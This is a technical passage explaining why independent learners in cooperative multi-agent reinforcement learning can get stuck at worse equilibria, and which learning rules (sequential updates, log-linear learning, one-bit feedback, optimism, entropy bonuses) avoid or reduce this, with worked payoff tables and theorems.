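The 2/9 figure is specific to this learning rule. Many programs instead store a policy as a set of scores and convert them into probabilities with a "softmax" function. Following the slope in the scores bends the line between the two regions, which changes the share of bad starts. The share stays above zero because both agents still move towards b whenever both probabilities are below 1/3.

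The trouble comes from having two separate learners. A central planner that chooses among the four joint actions can move probability directly from (b,b) to (a,a), and any such shift raises the expected reward. Separate agents can only get from (b,b) to (a,a) by passing through mismatches, where the reward is 0. Garrido-Merchán points out more generally that treating a shared-reward game as a single-agent problem is correct for a central planner but wrong for independent learners. The best value is the same in both cases, but the single-agent version leaves out how each agent can know which joint action the others are moving toward.

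The trap in the one-state game also exists in games with several states. In another example by Zhang and colleagues, each of two agents can stay in a safe state with a reward of 1 per step, or leave for a waiting area with no reward. If both are in the waiting area, each will probably move on to a state with a reward of 10. When both agents always try to leave, the pair averages about 6.18 per step, and when both try to stay, about 1.87. But leaving is a waste of time if the other agent almost never leaves. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both agents start with a low enough probability of leaving, they learn to stay.

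### More actions and other learning methods

The 2/9 in the small game would be much larger if mismatches carried a large penalty. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with three actions per player in which the penalty for any mismatch is 30.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
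| **Action 0** | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| **Action 1** | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| **Action 2** | −30 | −30 | 1 |

All three matching pairs are equilibria, and policy gradient can stop at any of them. To move from 5 to 10, the players would have to make action 0 more likely, but this also makes mismatches more likely, and at first the loss from mismatches outweighs the gain. If the players use only actions 0 and 1, the calculation from the smaller game still applies, except that the dividing line is now where their probabilities of action 0 add up to 14/15. About 44 per cent of random starts then end at 5 instead of 10. Learning still does much better than choosing among all three actions at random, which gives an average reward of about −18.

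Ye and colleagues prove the general result for policy-gradient methods in which each agent has its own policy. In some games, a region of starting points with positive volume leads to a suboptimal policy if the learning rate is small enough. The proof uses a game with payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every diagonal entry except the largest is a trap, surrounded by a neighborhood that the learners never leave. The theorem assumes that the policies vary smoothly with the learners' parameters and that the learners can represent every product policy. The traps therefore exist even when the learners can represent the best policy, so a larger neural network would not remove them.

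A positive volume may still be small, so it matters where learners start. Programs often give all actions equal probability at first. That would work in both games above, because the best action also has the highest average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. It fails if we change the three-action game so that the reward is 5 whenever neither player chooses action 0. Against a random partner, action 0 then averages −16.7 and each of the others averages −6.7. Both players learn to avoid action 0 and end at 5, although they could get 10 by both choosing it.

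Larger games also tend to have more bad equilibria. Ye and colleagues note that a 5 × 5 table of random shared rewards has about 2.8 equilibria on average, because each entry has a one in nine chance of being the highest in both its row and its column. The same reasoning applies to three robots with six actions each. Each of the 216 joint actions has 15 neighbors that differ in one robot's action, so it is an equilibrium with probability 1/16. That makes 13.5 equilibria on average, only one of which is the best. Real tasks don't have random rewards, so these numbers show only that bad equilibria can arise without special design.

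The second theorem by Ye and colleagues concerns value decomposition, a family of methods that learn how good actions are instead of directly adjusting the probability of choosing them. Such a method estimates the value of every joint action and gives each agent private scores for its own actions. The scores must be set so that if every agent picks its own top-scoring action, the result is a joint action with the highest estimated value. This lets the agents choose their actions separately.

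This tie creates traps of its own, as another of their games shows.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | −20 | 10 |
| **Action 1** | 10 | 9 |

Suppose both agents' private scores currently favor action 1, which pays 9 when both choose it. The estimate for that pair must then be at least as high as the estimates for the two outcomes that pay 10. Under this restriction, the closest fit to the data estimates all three outcomes at their average reward, 29/3, or about 9.67. Any small change to these estimates makes the fit worse. A better fit requires one agent's private scores to change enough to favor action 0, but small steps don't lead there, so the agents keep collecting 9.

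Ye and colleagues prove that any value-decomposition method that can represent every possible table of joint values will converge to a suboptimal policy in some games from some starting points. This result is weaker than theirs for policy gradient because the game may depend on the method, and the proof identifies particular starting points without showing that they fill a region of positive volume. It therefore rules out a guarantee of optimality from every starting point, but gives little information about how often these methods fail.

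Neither theorem shows that every learning rule fails. Ye and colleagues also prove that a different training procedure, in which agents choose one after another, can keep the optimality guarantee of a single-agent method when every agent sees the full state.

### When agents cannot see the full state

So far every agent has seen the full state, and the agents have at least reached an equilibrium. With partial observation, they can end up at a flat point that isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that can't tell two states apart has to use the same action probabilities in both.

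Zhang and colleagues show this with a game in which only one agent makes decisions. It chooses ℓ or r at every step without seeing the state, which can be L, M or R. The reward is 1 in L and R and 0 in M.

| Hidden state | After ℓ | After r |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

If the agent chooses ℓ with probability p, the long-run average reward is

$$J(p)=1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p(1-p)}.$$

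At p = 1/2, the hidden state spends a third of its time in each position, and the average reward is 2/3. Choosing ℓ more often would help in L and hurt equally in R. The agent can't tell L from R, so the two effects cancel. The slope of the average reward is therefore zero, and an agent that follows it stops. But the agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Setting p = 1/4 gives an average of 10/13 (about 0.77), and always choosing the same action gives 1. So p = 1/2 is not a Nash equilibrium, even among policies that ignore the hidden state.

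In this example, the agent gets stuck only if it starts at exactly p = 1/2, the lowest point of J. From any other start, it moves away from that point and approaches the best value. Equal probabilities are a common starting point, and Ding and colleagues start their exact-slope method there, but with sampled data, noise would soon push an agent off such a point. Remembering its own actions would also help the agent, because two ℓ moves in a row bring the hidden state to L from any state, so the agent would then know the state.

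However, it is easy to build a trap that holds learners in place. Suppose a robot with no memory has to choose between a and b twice in a row. It earns 2 for choosing a both times, 1 for choosing b both times and nothing for a mixture. Since it can't tell the two choices apart, it chooses a with the same probability p each time, so in effect it plays the earlier coordination game with itself. Its expected reward is 1 − 2p + 3p². If p starts below 1/3, the robot learns always to choose b and earns 1, even though it could earn 2 by switching to a without anyone else's cooperation.

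In a cooperative game, the shared return is still a potential under partial observation, because it rises whenever one agent switches to a better policy. But agents can no longer rely on the return's slope to find better policies. If they instead take turns, each finding a nearly best response to the others' current policies, the shared return keeps rising until no agent can gain much by changing its own policy.

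Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, turn this idea into a theorem for one coordinator and n identical local agents. At each step, the coordinator sees the states of only k local agents, and each local agent sees only its own state and the coordinator's. The coordinator learns a nearly best response while the local agents keep their policy fixed, then the local agents learn one while the coordinator keeps its policy fixed. With high probability, they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error shrinks roughly as 1/√k. To halve the error, a warehouse coordinator would have to observe about four times as many robots.

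Their result depends on the local agents being interchangeable, because only then can a small sample stand in for all of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhou and others that gives convergence rates in a class of potential games for agents on a network who each see only part of it. Their own theorem for the plain learning rule guarantees only that the slope becomes small, up to an error that depends on how far each agent can see and how well it can estimate values. Their hidden-state game shows that the slope can be small without the agents being at an equilibrium.

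Anand and Karmarkar's guarantee is stronger in that respect, but it covers only deviations to policies that use the same limited information. They note that, in general, agents under these limits can't learn or use the policy that would be best if they saw everything. Even among the policies they can use, taking turns does not lead to the best one. In the two-action game of Zhang and colleagues, if one agent plays b, the other's best response is b, and the pair keeps getting a reward of 1.

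## Which learning rules do reach the best outcome, and what do they require?

Some learning rules avoid or shrink the trap of a worse equilibrium, but they need more information or far more time, or they aim for something slightly different from the best outcome. The two-action game of Zhang and colleagues illustrates the differences. Both agents earn 2 at (a,a), 1 at (b,b), and 0 if their actions differ, so (b,b) is the trap.

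### Choosing in turn

Ye and colleagues turn the multi-agent problem into a single-learner problem. During training, the agents choose one after another, and each sees the choices already made. In the two-action game, agent 1 picks a or b, and agent 2 sees that choice before picking its own action. With more agents, each real state gets extra "virtual" states that record who has chosen what so far, and the reward arrives only after the last agent has chosen. For n agents, the discount factor becomes γ^(1/n). The n small steps then discount the future as much as one real step did, which keeps the ranking of policies the same.

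To see why this removes the trap, let p be the probability that agent 1 plays a. Let x be the probability that agent 2 answers a with a, and y the probability that it answers b with a. The expected reward is

$$J=2px+(1-p)(1-y).$$

Before, agent 2 had only one probability to adjust, so if it played a more often, the agents got the reward at (b,b) less often. Now it has a separate probability, x, of playing a when agent 1 plays a. The slope of the expected reward in x is 2p, which is never negative, so agent 2 can learn to answer a with a without lowering the reward. Once x is above one half, agent 1 gains by switching to a.

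Ye and colleagues prove that the whole procedure finds the best joint policy if every agent observes the full state and the single-agent method always finds the best policy. The single-agent method also determines whether the guarantee is asymptotic or finite-time, and under what conditions it holds. One of these conditions matters even in this small game, because if the learner stops choosing a as a first move before x has risen, then p is 0, the slope in x is also 0, and the learner never learns the value of a.

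After training, the agents have to act simultaneously again, a step Ye and colleagues call distillation. Each agent gets a copy of the learned policy, works through the whole sequence of choices by itself, and takes only its own action. The agents don't need to send messages, but they need the same view of the state and the same way of breaking ties.

With three robots that have six actions each, the procedure turns every real state into 43 states. Each additional robot multiplies that number by about six, so a method that stores a value for each state soon becomes unworkable.

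### Noisy choice

In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action. It picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the utility the agent would get from that action if the others kept their current actions. β controls how random the choice is. At β = 0 the agent picks uniformly at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks an action with the highest utility. The agent needs to know the utility of each of its actions, including those it doesn't take.

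In a potential game, the share of time that the group spends at each joint action is proportional to e^(βΦ), where Φ is the potential. A shared reward is a potential, so the group spends the most time at the best outcome. This happens because agents sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. An agent loses 1 by switching away from (b,b) on its own and 2 by switching away from (a,a), so the pair leaves (b,b) more easily.

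When agents have separate rewards, the same mechanism can favor the worse outcome. Garrido-Merchán shows this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare, and can catch the stag only together.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Hunting the stag together and hunting the hare together are both equilibria, and the stag is better for both hunters. But a hunter who switches alone loses only 1 when both are hunting the stag, and 2 when both are hunting the hare. These are the same losses as in the two-action game, with the good and bad outcomes swapped. Log-linear learning depends only on such losses, so it produces the same percentages in both games, also with the good and bad outcomes swapped.

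| β | Time at (a,a), or at both hare | Time at (b,b), or at both stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The rule doesn't account for the harm an agent's mistake does to its partner. When one hunter leaves the stag, the other's payoff drops from 4 to 1, but the first hunter's calculation doesn't include this loss. Under a shared reward, an agent's own loss is everyone's loss, so its calculation includes the harm to others. Garrido-Merchán stresses that more data or a larger network would not help the hunters, because the learning has worked as designed.

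Even with a shared reward, the guarantee applies only in the long run, which can be very long. At β = 10, an agent at (b,b) tries action a about once in 22,000 reconsiderations. Larger penalties make the wait much longer. In the three-action game from the previous section, where the penalty for every mismatch is 30, the pair needs a β of about 0.92 to spend 99 per cent of its time at the outcome worth 10. Leaving the outcome worth 5 then takes on the order of a hundred trillion reconsiderations.

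Log-linear learning is a rule for games with a single state. With several states, the value of an action also depends on what the agents will do later, which changes as they learn. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022) addresses this and proves that agents reach the best equilibrium with probability one in Markov games with a shared reward. *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) gives four variants for agents that don't know the game in advance. These combine log-linear learning with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of actions from experience. They end at or near the best equilibrium, with a bound on the remaining gap. Both papers' guarantees are asymptotic. A table of the estimates needs an entry for every joint action in every state, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The 2023 paper leaves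 scaling to larger problems for future work.

### Agents that see only their own rewards

A completely uncoupled rule uses only an agent's own past actions and rewards. In 2014, Marden and others found such a rule that maximizes welfare, even when the agents' rewards differ. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) restates how it works.

Each agent remembers a usual action and the reward that came with it, and is either "content" or "discontent". A content agent repeats its usual action and very rarely tries another, with probability ε^c, where ε is small and c is at least the number of agents. If its reward changes, it usually becomes discontent. A discontent agent picks actions at random. After each try, it becomes content and adopts that action as its usual one with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the reward it just got, on a scale from 0 to 1.

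Suppose all N agents are discontent and happen to try the joint action a. The probability that they all become content at once is

$$\prod_{i}\varepsilon^{\,1-u_i(a)}=\varepsilon^{\,N-W(a)}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities adds the rewards in the exponent, so the group is most likely to settle where welfare is highest, even though no agent knows what the others earn. Shah and Marden use a prisoner's dilemma as an example.

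| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Defect** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

With ε = 0.01, two discontent agents that both cooperate have a 1 in 100 chance of settling on that outcome. The chance is about 1 in 250 if exactly one defects and about 1 in 1,600 if both do. By the theorem, as ε goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at joint actions with the highest welfare, even if those aren't equilibria. In the corridor from the first section, for example, this rule would lead both robots to keep to the side.

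The theorem requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that what any group of agents does must affect some agent outside the group. Otherwise some agents could stay content while the others were doing badly.

This guarantee is strong given how little information the agents need, but learning is very slow. For two agents to be 20 times as likely to settle when both cooperate as when one defects, ε has to be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and a content agent then tries something new about once in 10¹³ rounds. Adding agents makes experiments even rarer, because c has to grow with the number of agents.

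### One bit per agent

A little communication speeds this up a lot. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the idea to Markov games with any number of states. In each trial, every agent draws a policy at random and keeps it for a fixed number of steps, with a few random actions mixed in. It uses its own rewards to estimate how well it did and how well it could have done with the same partners. If it could have done much better, it sends a 0 to everyone. Otherwise it sends a 1 with a probability that rises with its reward.

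Each agent counts how often each of its policies was part of a trial in which everybody sent a 1, then commits to the policy with the highest count. In the two-action game, for instance, the signals can be set so that an agent always sends a 1 when it earns 2 and does so half the time when it earns 1. At a mismatch both agents could do better, so both send a 0. Over 100 random trials, we can expect both agents to send a 1 in about 25 trials at (a,a) and about 6 at (b,b), so both will very probably commit to a.

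The target here is the equilibrium with the highest welfare. An outcome counts as an equilibrium if no agent could gain more than a set amount by changing only its own policy, and the designer chooses that amount. If the designer sets no limit, the target becomes the joint policy with the highest welfare. The designer can also measure welfare by the product of the agents' returns, for example, instead of their sum, which favors more equal outcomes.

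Kiremitci and colleagues prove a finite-time guarantee that the total welfare lost over T steps, compared with the best equilibrium, is at most the sum of a term that grows with log T and one that grows in proportion to T. The second term comes from the random actions mixed into the trials, which slightly distort the comparison. The average loss per step therefore shrinks to a low level but not necessarily to zero. The proof also assumes that there is only one best equilibrium, because if there were two, the agents could each commit to their part of a different one.

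The result requires more trials than the logarithm suggests, because in the proof the number of trials grows at least with the square of the number of joint policies. A robot with 6 actions and 10 states has about 60 million deterministic policies, so two such robots have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ joint policies. Kiremitci and colleagues suggest searching a smaller class of policies in practice, but this gives up the guarantee of finding the best one.

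Every agent must also see the full state and hear every other agent's bit. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) drops the second requirement for games with a single state. Its agents talk only to their current neighbors and pass on time-stamped tables of everyone's recent signals. If the network stays connected, it is enough for n agents to pass on the signals from the last n − 1 trials, and the guarantee has the same form as before.

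### Optimistic updates

Playing *a* looks bad to an agent whose partner mostly plays *b*. An optimistic agent gives more weight to cases where its partner's action fits its own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by averaging e^(λr) instead of the reward r, where λ sets the degree of optimism.

If agent 2 plays a with probability q, the optimistic agent 1 compares q·e^(2λ) + (1 − q) for a with q + (1 − q)·e^λ for b. It moves towards a whenever

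$$q>\frac{1}{e^{\lambda}+2}.$$

As λ approaches 0, this threshold approaches 1/3, its value for ordinary learners. At λ = 2 it is about 0.11, and the share of random starting points that lead to (b,b) falls from 22 per cent to 2.3 per cent. More optimism shrinks this share further, but never to zero.

The theorem in the 2025 paper shows that the deterministic policies at which an optimistic learner can stop are exactly the deterministic Nash equilibria, provided that every state is a possible starting state. Since (b,b) is one of these equilibria, the theorem doesn't guarantee the best outcome, and the paper gives no convergence rate. In its gridworld test, two agents did best by meeting at a point where a small error by either brought a penalty of 10. Meeting at a safer spot was a worse equilibrium. Ordinary learners mostly ended at the safer spot and optimistic ones at the better one. In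 a ball-balancing task the gain was much smaller, with optimistic learners averaging 169.2 over ten runs against 167.1 for ordinary learners.

An agent needs to observe only the state, its own action and the shared reward, so its tables don't grow with the number of agents. But the version that learns from samples assumes that the joint action determines the next state. If chance also plays a role, the agent also learns to expect good luck.

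### A bonus for randomness

Another approach is to change the objective so that it has only one peak. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the two-action game in a 2026 paper, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random each agent's policy is. The agents then maximize J + τH, where H is the entropy and τ is the strength of the bonus.

The shared reward of the two-action game has an upward curvature of at most 3, which creates two separate peaks. The entropy has a downward curvature of at least 4 everywhere. If τ is above 3/4, the entropy bonus outweighs the reward's upward curvature everywhere, and only one peak remains. Zhang and colleagues prove the same for agents on a network, where learning converges to the highest value of the new objective if the bonus is strong enough.

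In other respects this guarantee is stronger than most of those above. It is a finite-time result, it applies to the last joint policy and not just the best one along the way, and it holds when agents see only their own part of the state. The remaining error depends on how well each agent can estimate values from its neighborhood, so the work needed for the estimates depends on the size of the neighborhood, not the whole group. The guarantee requires that the influence of distant agents fade quickly and that every agent keep a minimum probability of each action throughout.

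However, the new objective differs from welfare. With τ = 0.8, its only peak in the two-action game is where each agent plays action a about 89 per cent of the time, which gives an average shared reward of 1.59. That is much better than being stuck at 1, but worse than the 1.78 that ordinary learners average from random starting points.

The loss can be far larger. Suppose that in the three-action game both players get 10 if both choose action 0, 5 if neither does, and −30 if only one does. A bonus of τ = 19 is just enough to leave the changed objective with one peak. At that peak, each player chooses action 0 about 11 per cent of the time, and the average reward is −1.7. The learners reliably reach the global optimum of the changed objective, but they earn less than the 5 they would get at the bad equilibrium the bonus was meant to avoid. Slowly removing the bonus would then lead them to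 a reward of 5, not 10. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus a remedy rather than a universal fix.

### Rewards with diminishing returns

The two-action game is hard because action a is worth nothing unless both agents choose it. Some tasks have the opposite structure, called submodular, in which each additional action is worth less the more the agents have already done. If several drones monitor traffic, for example, a second drone over the same road adds nothing, and checking a road that a drone visited a minute ago is worth less than checking one that no drone has visited for an hour.

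In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026) let the drones plan one after another. Each drone finds its best policy given the fixed policies of the drones before it. If past visits don't reduce the value of new ones, the drones together achieve at least half of the best possible return, up to estimation error.

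On its turn, each drone adds at least as much value as its role in the best plan would have added then. Because of diminishing returns, that role would add no more to the finished plan than the drone already did. Adding every role from the best plan would therefore at most double the finished plan's value, so the finished plan is worth at least half as much as the best one. The team can end up with barely more than half. Suppose drone 1 can watch road X, worth 1.01, or road Y, worth 1, while drone 2 can only watch X. Drone 1 takes X and drone 2 adds nothing, so the team collects 1.01 out of a possible 2.01.

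When past visits do matter, the guaranteed fraction is

$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m},$$

where c_m is the largest share by which visits more than m steps ago can reduce the value of a new one. Each drone remembers its own last m positions. In one of the traffic settings that the team tested, the guarantee is about 25 per cent of the best return without memory and 44 per cent with a memory of three steps.

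This is a finite-sample guarantee, and the computation grows polynomially with the number of drones, although exponentially with m. After training, each drone needs only its own position and recent history. But the method requires a model of how the drones move, and no drone may affect another's movement, which rules out robots that block each other in a corridor. The guarantee is also a poor guide to typical performance. With at most 15 drones, a method without a comparable guarantee for teams got up to 6 per cent more than the sequential planner, using 20 times the computing time, but with 30 drones it got less than the planner.

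### When one agent does not follow the rule

Nearly all these theorems assume that every agent runs the same rule. In October 2026, Shah and Marden examined what happens to the content-or-discontent rule when one agent doesn't follow it.

The first case studied is an agent that acts at random, as a faulty robot might. The other agents' rewards keep changing, so they stay discontent forever, and the whole group ends up choosing at random. This lowers rewards even when all agents share the same reward. In the two-action game, an agent with a random partner could earn 1 on average by always playing *a*, but under this rule it also plays randomly and earns 0.75.

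An agent that always repeats the same action can also mislead the others, even if that action is right. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, its reward no longer influences what happens. The other agent is effectively learning alone, so it defects and gets 0.8, and welfare is 0.8 instead of 1.

Shah and Marden use a three-agent game to prove that no other completely uncoupled rule can fix this for every interdependent game. Suppose agent 3 is stuck on one action. Agent 1 then earns 0 from its first action and 0.1 from its second, whatever agent 2 does. In one version, agent 1's first action allows agent 2 to earn 0.9, so it is better for the pair. In another, it allows agent 2 to earn at most 0.1, so the second action is better. Agent 1 gets the same rewards in both versions, so a rule that relies only on those rewards cannot choose correctly in both.

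The deviant may also be pursuing its own interest, which doesn't require a clever strategy. It can run the same rule as everyone else but feed in false rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent replaces its rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The rule then maximizes the sum of the other agent's true rewards and these false ones, which is 0.52 if both cooperate and 0.9 if only the deviant defects. The group therefore settles on the second outcome, where the deviant gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the other agent gets 0 instead of 0.5.

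The same trick works against any completely uncoupled rule that always maximizes welfare, because such a rule can't distinguish false rewards from true ones. Shah and Marden conclude that for every such rule, there is a game in which some agent gains by deviating. If all agents share one reward, none of them gains by deviating, since the best outcome already gives each the most it can get. If they have different owners and different rewards, removing the incentive to deviate would take something outside the learning rule, such as payments.

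Shah and Marden suggest that communication might make welfare-maximizing rules more robust, but in the one-bit method it also creates new weak points. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that an agent can increase its own weight in the group's welfare by changing one parameter of its signals. Because only unanimous trials count, one broken transmitter that always sends a 0 would also stop the group from learning anything.

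### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may also have to work with partners whose rule it doesn't know, which researchers call ad hoc teamwork. Only modest results have been proved for this case. The 2023 paper on Logit-Q shows that its rules respond well to partners that always take the same action in the same state. Bandyopadhyay's theorem, described earlier, covers more capable partners, but only after the agent has watched them.

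Some such period of observation is unavoidable. Suppose a newcomer to the two-action game knows only that its partner always plays a or always plays b. If the newcomer plays a with probability x in the first round, it gets on average a fraction x of the best available reward with a partner that plays a, and 1 − x with a partner that plays b, so it can't guarantee more than half. With ten possible conventions, it couldn't guarantee more than a tenth.

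From the second round on, the newcomer can copy its partner's last action, which is the best reply to either kind of partner. But if two newcomers both use this rule and start with different actions, they will swap actions every round and earn 0 forever. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to copy, they would match after two rounds on average, though they would end at (b,b) as often as at (a,a).

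## How far do the proofs cover the methods in use?

Most of the learning rules in the previous section keep a table with an entry for every joint action or joint policy. This is feasible for two robots in a corridor but not for a hundred in a warehouse. Practitioners therefore replace the tables with neural networks, and they mostly use methods adapted from single-agent learning. Some of these methods have no theorem for the multi-agent case. Others approximate a procedure that does have one, but the approximation usually breaks an assumption of the proof.

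### Training together, acting apart

*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning. During training, often in a simulator, a network called the critic learns to estimate future return from the full state and often from every agent's action too. Each agent's policy takes as input only the observations that the agent will have in use. After training, the developers discard the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations.

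The critic helps because each robot's environment changes whenever another robot learns. If robot B starts blocking an aisle, robot A's returns drop, and a critic that takes B's actions as input can attribute the drop to B. But even if the agents know the value of a joint action, they still don't know which of them should change. In an example by Li and colleagues, three agents each name a whole number and succeed only if the numbers add up to 10. If all three say 3, the total is 9, and each agent can see that raising its own number by 1 would make the total 10. So all three move to 4, and the total is 12.

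### Scores that each agent can maximise alone

Value decomposition, introduced earlier, handles this by requiring that the agents' own top-scoring actions together form a joint action with the highest estimated value. With Q for the estimated joint value and Qᵢ for agent i's private scores, the condition is

$$\Big(\arg\max_{a_1}Q_1(a_1),\ldots,\arg\max_{a_n}Q_n(a_n)\Big)\in\arg\max_{a}Q(a).$$

VDN (value-decomposition networks) estimates the joint value as the sum of the private scores. QMIX allows any combination in which the joint value never falls when one agent's score rises. Both forms satisfy the condition automatically, but they can't represent some games, including a small one in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023).

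| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **Action 1** | 2 | −1 |

If the table were a sum of private scores, its two diagonals would have the same total, but here they total −1 and 4. QMIX's form fails because each agent's better action depends on what its partner does. Agent 1 does better with action 1 when agent 2 plays 0 and with action 0 when agent 2 plays 1, so each action would need a higher score than the other.

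The agents can lose the whole reward because of this misfit. If the data cover all four joint actions equally, the closest additive fit gives its highest estimate, 1.25, to both agents playing 0. The closest fit of QMIX's form gives 4/3 to that outcome and to the two outcomes worth 2, and −1 to both agents playing 1. Under either fit, both agents score action 0 higher, so they play it and earn 0 instead of 2.

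Fresh data don't necessarily help. Suppose the agents mostly play (0,0), occasionally experiment one at a time, and refit an additive estimate to the results. Either agent gains 2 by switching alone, so the estimate for both switching is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. They both switch and get −1. Now either agent gains 3 by switching back alone, so the estimate for both switching back is −1 + 3 + 3 = 5, and they return to (0,0). The pair can alternate forever between the two worst outcomes. Real programs reuse old data and change their estimates gradually, which may break the cycle.

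QPLEX, a later method, imposes only the condition. It can represent this game by having agent 1 score action 0 higher and agent 2 score action 1 higher. But training still has to find those scores, and Ye and colleagues proved that value decomposition methods with this much freedom can get stuck at worse outcomes.

### Updating everyone at once

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) instead adjusts the policies directly. It extends PPO, a popular single-agent method that is also common in language-model training. PPO collects data with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average. It then maximises

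$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

If ε is 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further benefit, which discourages large policy changes in one update. MAPPO applies this rule to all agents at once, with one critic for the whole team.

MAPPO works well on common benchmarks. One is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of video game units fights an enemy team. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that MAPPO and a version without the joint critic win every battle on most of the challenge's maps. Yet MAPPO has no guarantee that an update will improve the team's return. Kuba and colleagues, who point this out, are promoting a rival method, but the game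 above shows why they are right.

Suppose both agents play action 0 with probability 0.7, which gives an average reward of 0.75. If one agent keeps this policy, the other gets an average reward of 0.6 from action 0 and 1.1 from action 1, so each agent would gain by switching to action 1 alone. If both switch fully, they get −1, the worst outcome in the game. Zhong and colleagues note that this happens whenever both agents start with a probability above 0.6 of playing action 0.

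Limiting how far each agent may move doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In a second game, from Kuba and colleagues, each agent picks a number and the reward is the product of the two. The agents draw their numbers from bell curves centred on −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. Each may shift its centre by at most 1. Agent 1 raises its centre to 0.75 because its partner's number is usually positive, and agent 2 lowers its centre to −0.75 because its partner's is usually negative. The average reward falls to −0.5625. With small enough steps, both agents would move towards zero and the reward would rise, in line with the theorem on independent policy gradient. But nobody knows in advance how small the steps must be, and very small steps make learning slow.

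### What sharing one policy can cost

By default, MAPPO also trains a single policy network and gives every agent a copy. All agents then learn from each other's data, but two agents with the same observation have to use the same action probabilities. Kuba and colleagues show how much this can cost. Take an even number n of robots and two aisles. The team earns 1 if the first half of the robots all take one aisle and the second half all take the other, and nothing otherwise. Robots with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they all take the first aisle with the same probability p, they earn on average

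$$2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}\le\frac{2}{2^{n}}.$$

Two robots can get at most half of the best reward, and ten robots at most 1/512 of it. No learning rule can do better, because the joint policy that earns the best reward isn't available to them.

Adding each robot's identity number to its observations removes this limit in principle, since the network can then treat the robots differently. Zhong and colleagues report that agents with different abilities or roles still interfere with each other's learning. But Li and colleagues list parameter sharing among techniques that have proved effective in many applications, and the StarCraft results support this. The two-aisle example is a worst case, and it shows only that developers can't assume sharing is harmless.

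### Updating one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues' own method updates the agents one after another, with each taking account of the changes already made. In the game where both agents played action 0 with probability 0.7, agent 1 switches first, to action 1. Given that change, action 0 would give agent 2 a reward of 2 and action 1 a reward of −1, so agent 2 chooses action 0. The reward rises from 0.75 to 2 instead of falling to −1.

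The general proof splits the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent:

$$A(s,a_1,\ldots,a_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}A_j(s,a_1,\ldots,a_{j-1},a_j).$$

Here Aⱼ is the change in expected return from fixing agent j's action, when the earlier agents' actions are already fixed and the later agents still follow their old policies. In the example, agent 1's switch raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 1.1, a gain of 0.35. The reward then rises by 0.9 if agent 2 chooses action 0 and falls by 2.1 if it chooses action 1. Simultaneous learners don't take that loss into account. The split works in every cooperative Markov game and doesn't require the joint value to be additive or monotone.

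With several states, a change of policy also changes which states the agents visit. Kuba and colleagues bound this effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. If the agents move from joint policy π to π′, then

$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ J(\pi)+\sum_{m=1}^{n}\big[L_m-C\,D_m\big],\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

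J is the shared return. L_m is agent m's expected advantage from its new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it and the states that the old policies visit. D_m is the largest KL divergence between its old and new policies in any state. Each agent can make its bracketed term zero by keeping its old policy, so the term's maximum is at least zero. If every agent maximises its term, the sum is also at least zero, and the return never falls.

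The agents also end up at Nash equilibria, provided that every possible update order always has some fixed chance of being chosen. If an agent could still gain by changing only its own policy, it would do so the next time it updated first. But the argument again covers only changes by one agent at a time, so the agents may not reach the best joint policy. In the two-action game where (a,a) gives a reward of 2 and (b,b) gives a reward of 1, two agents playing (b,b) will keep playing it.

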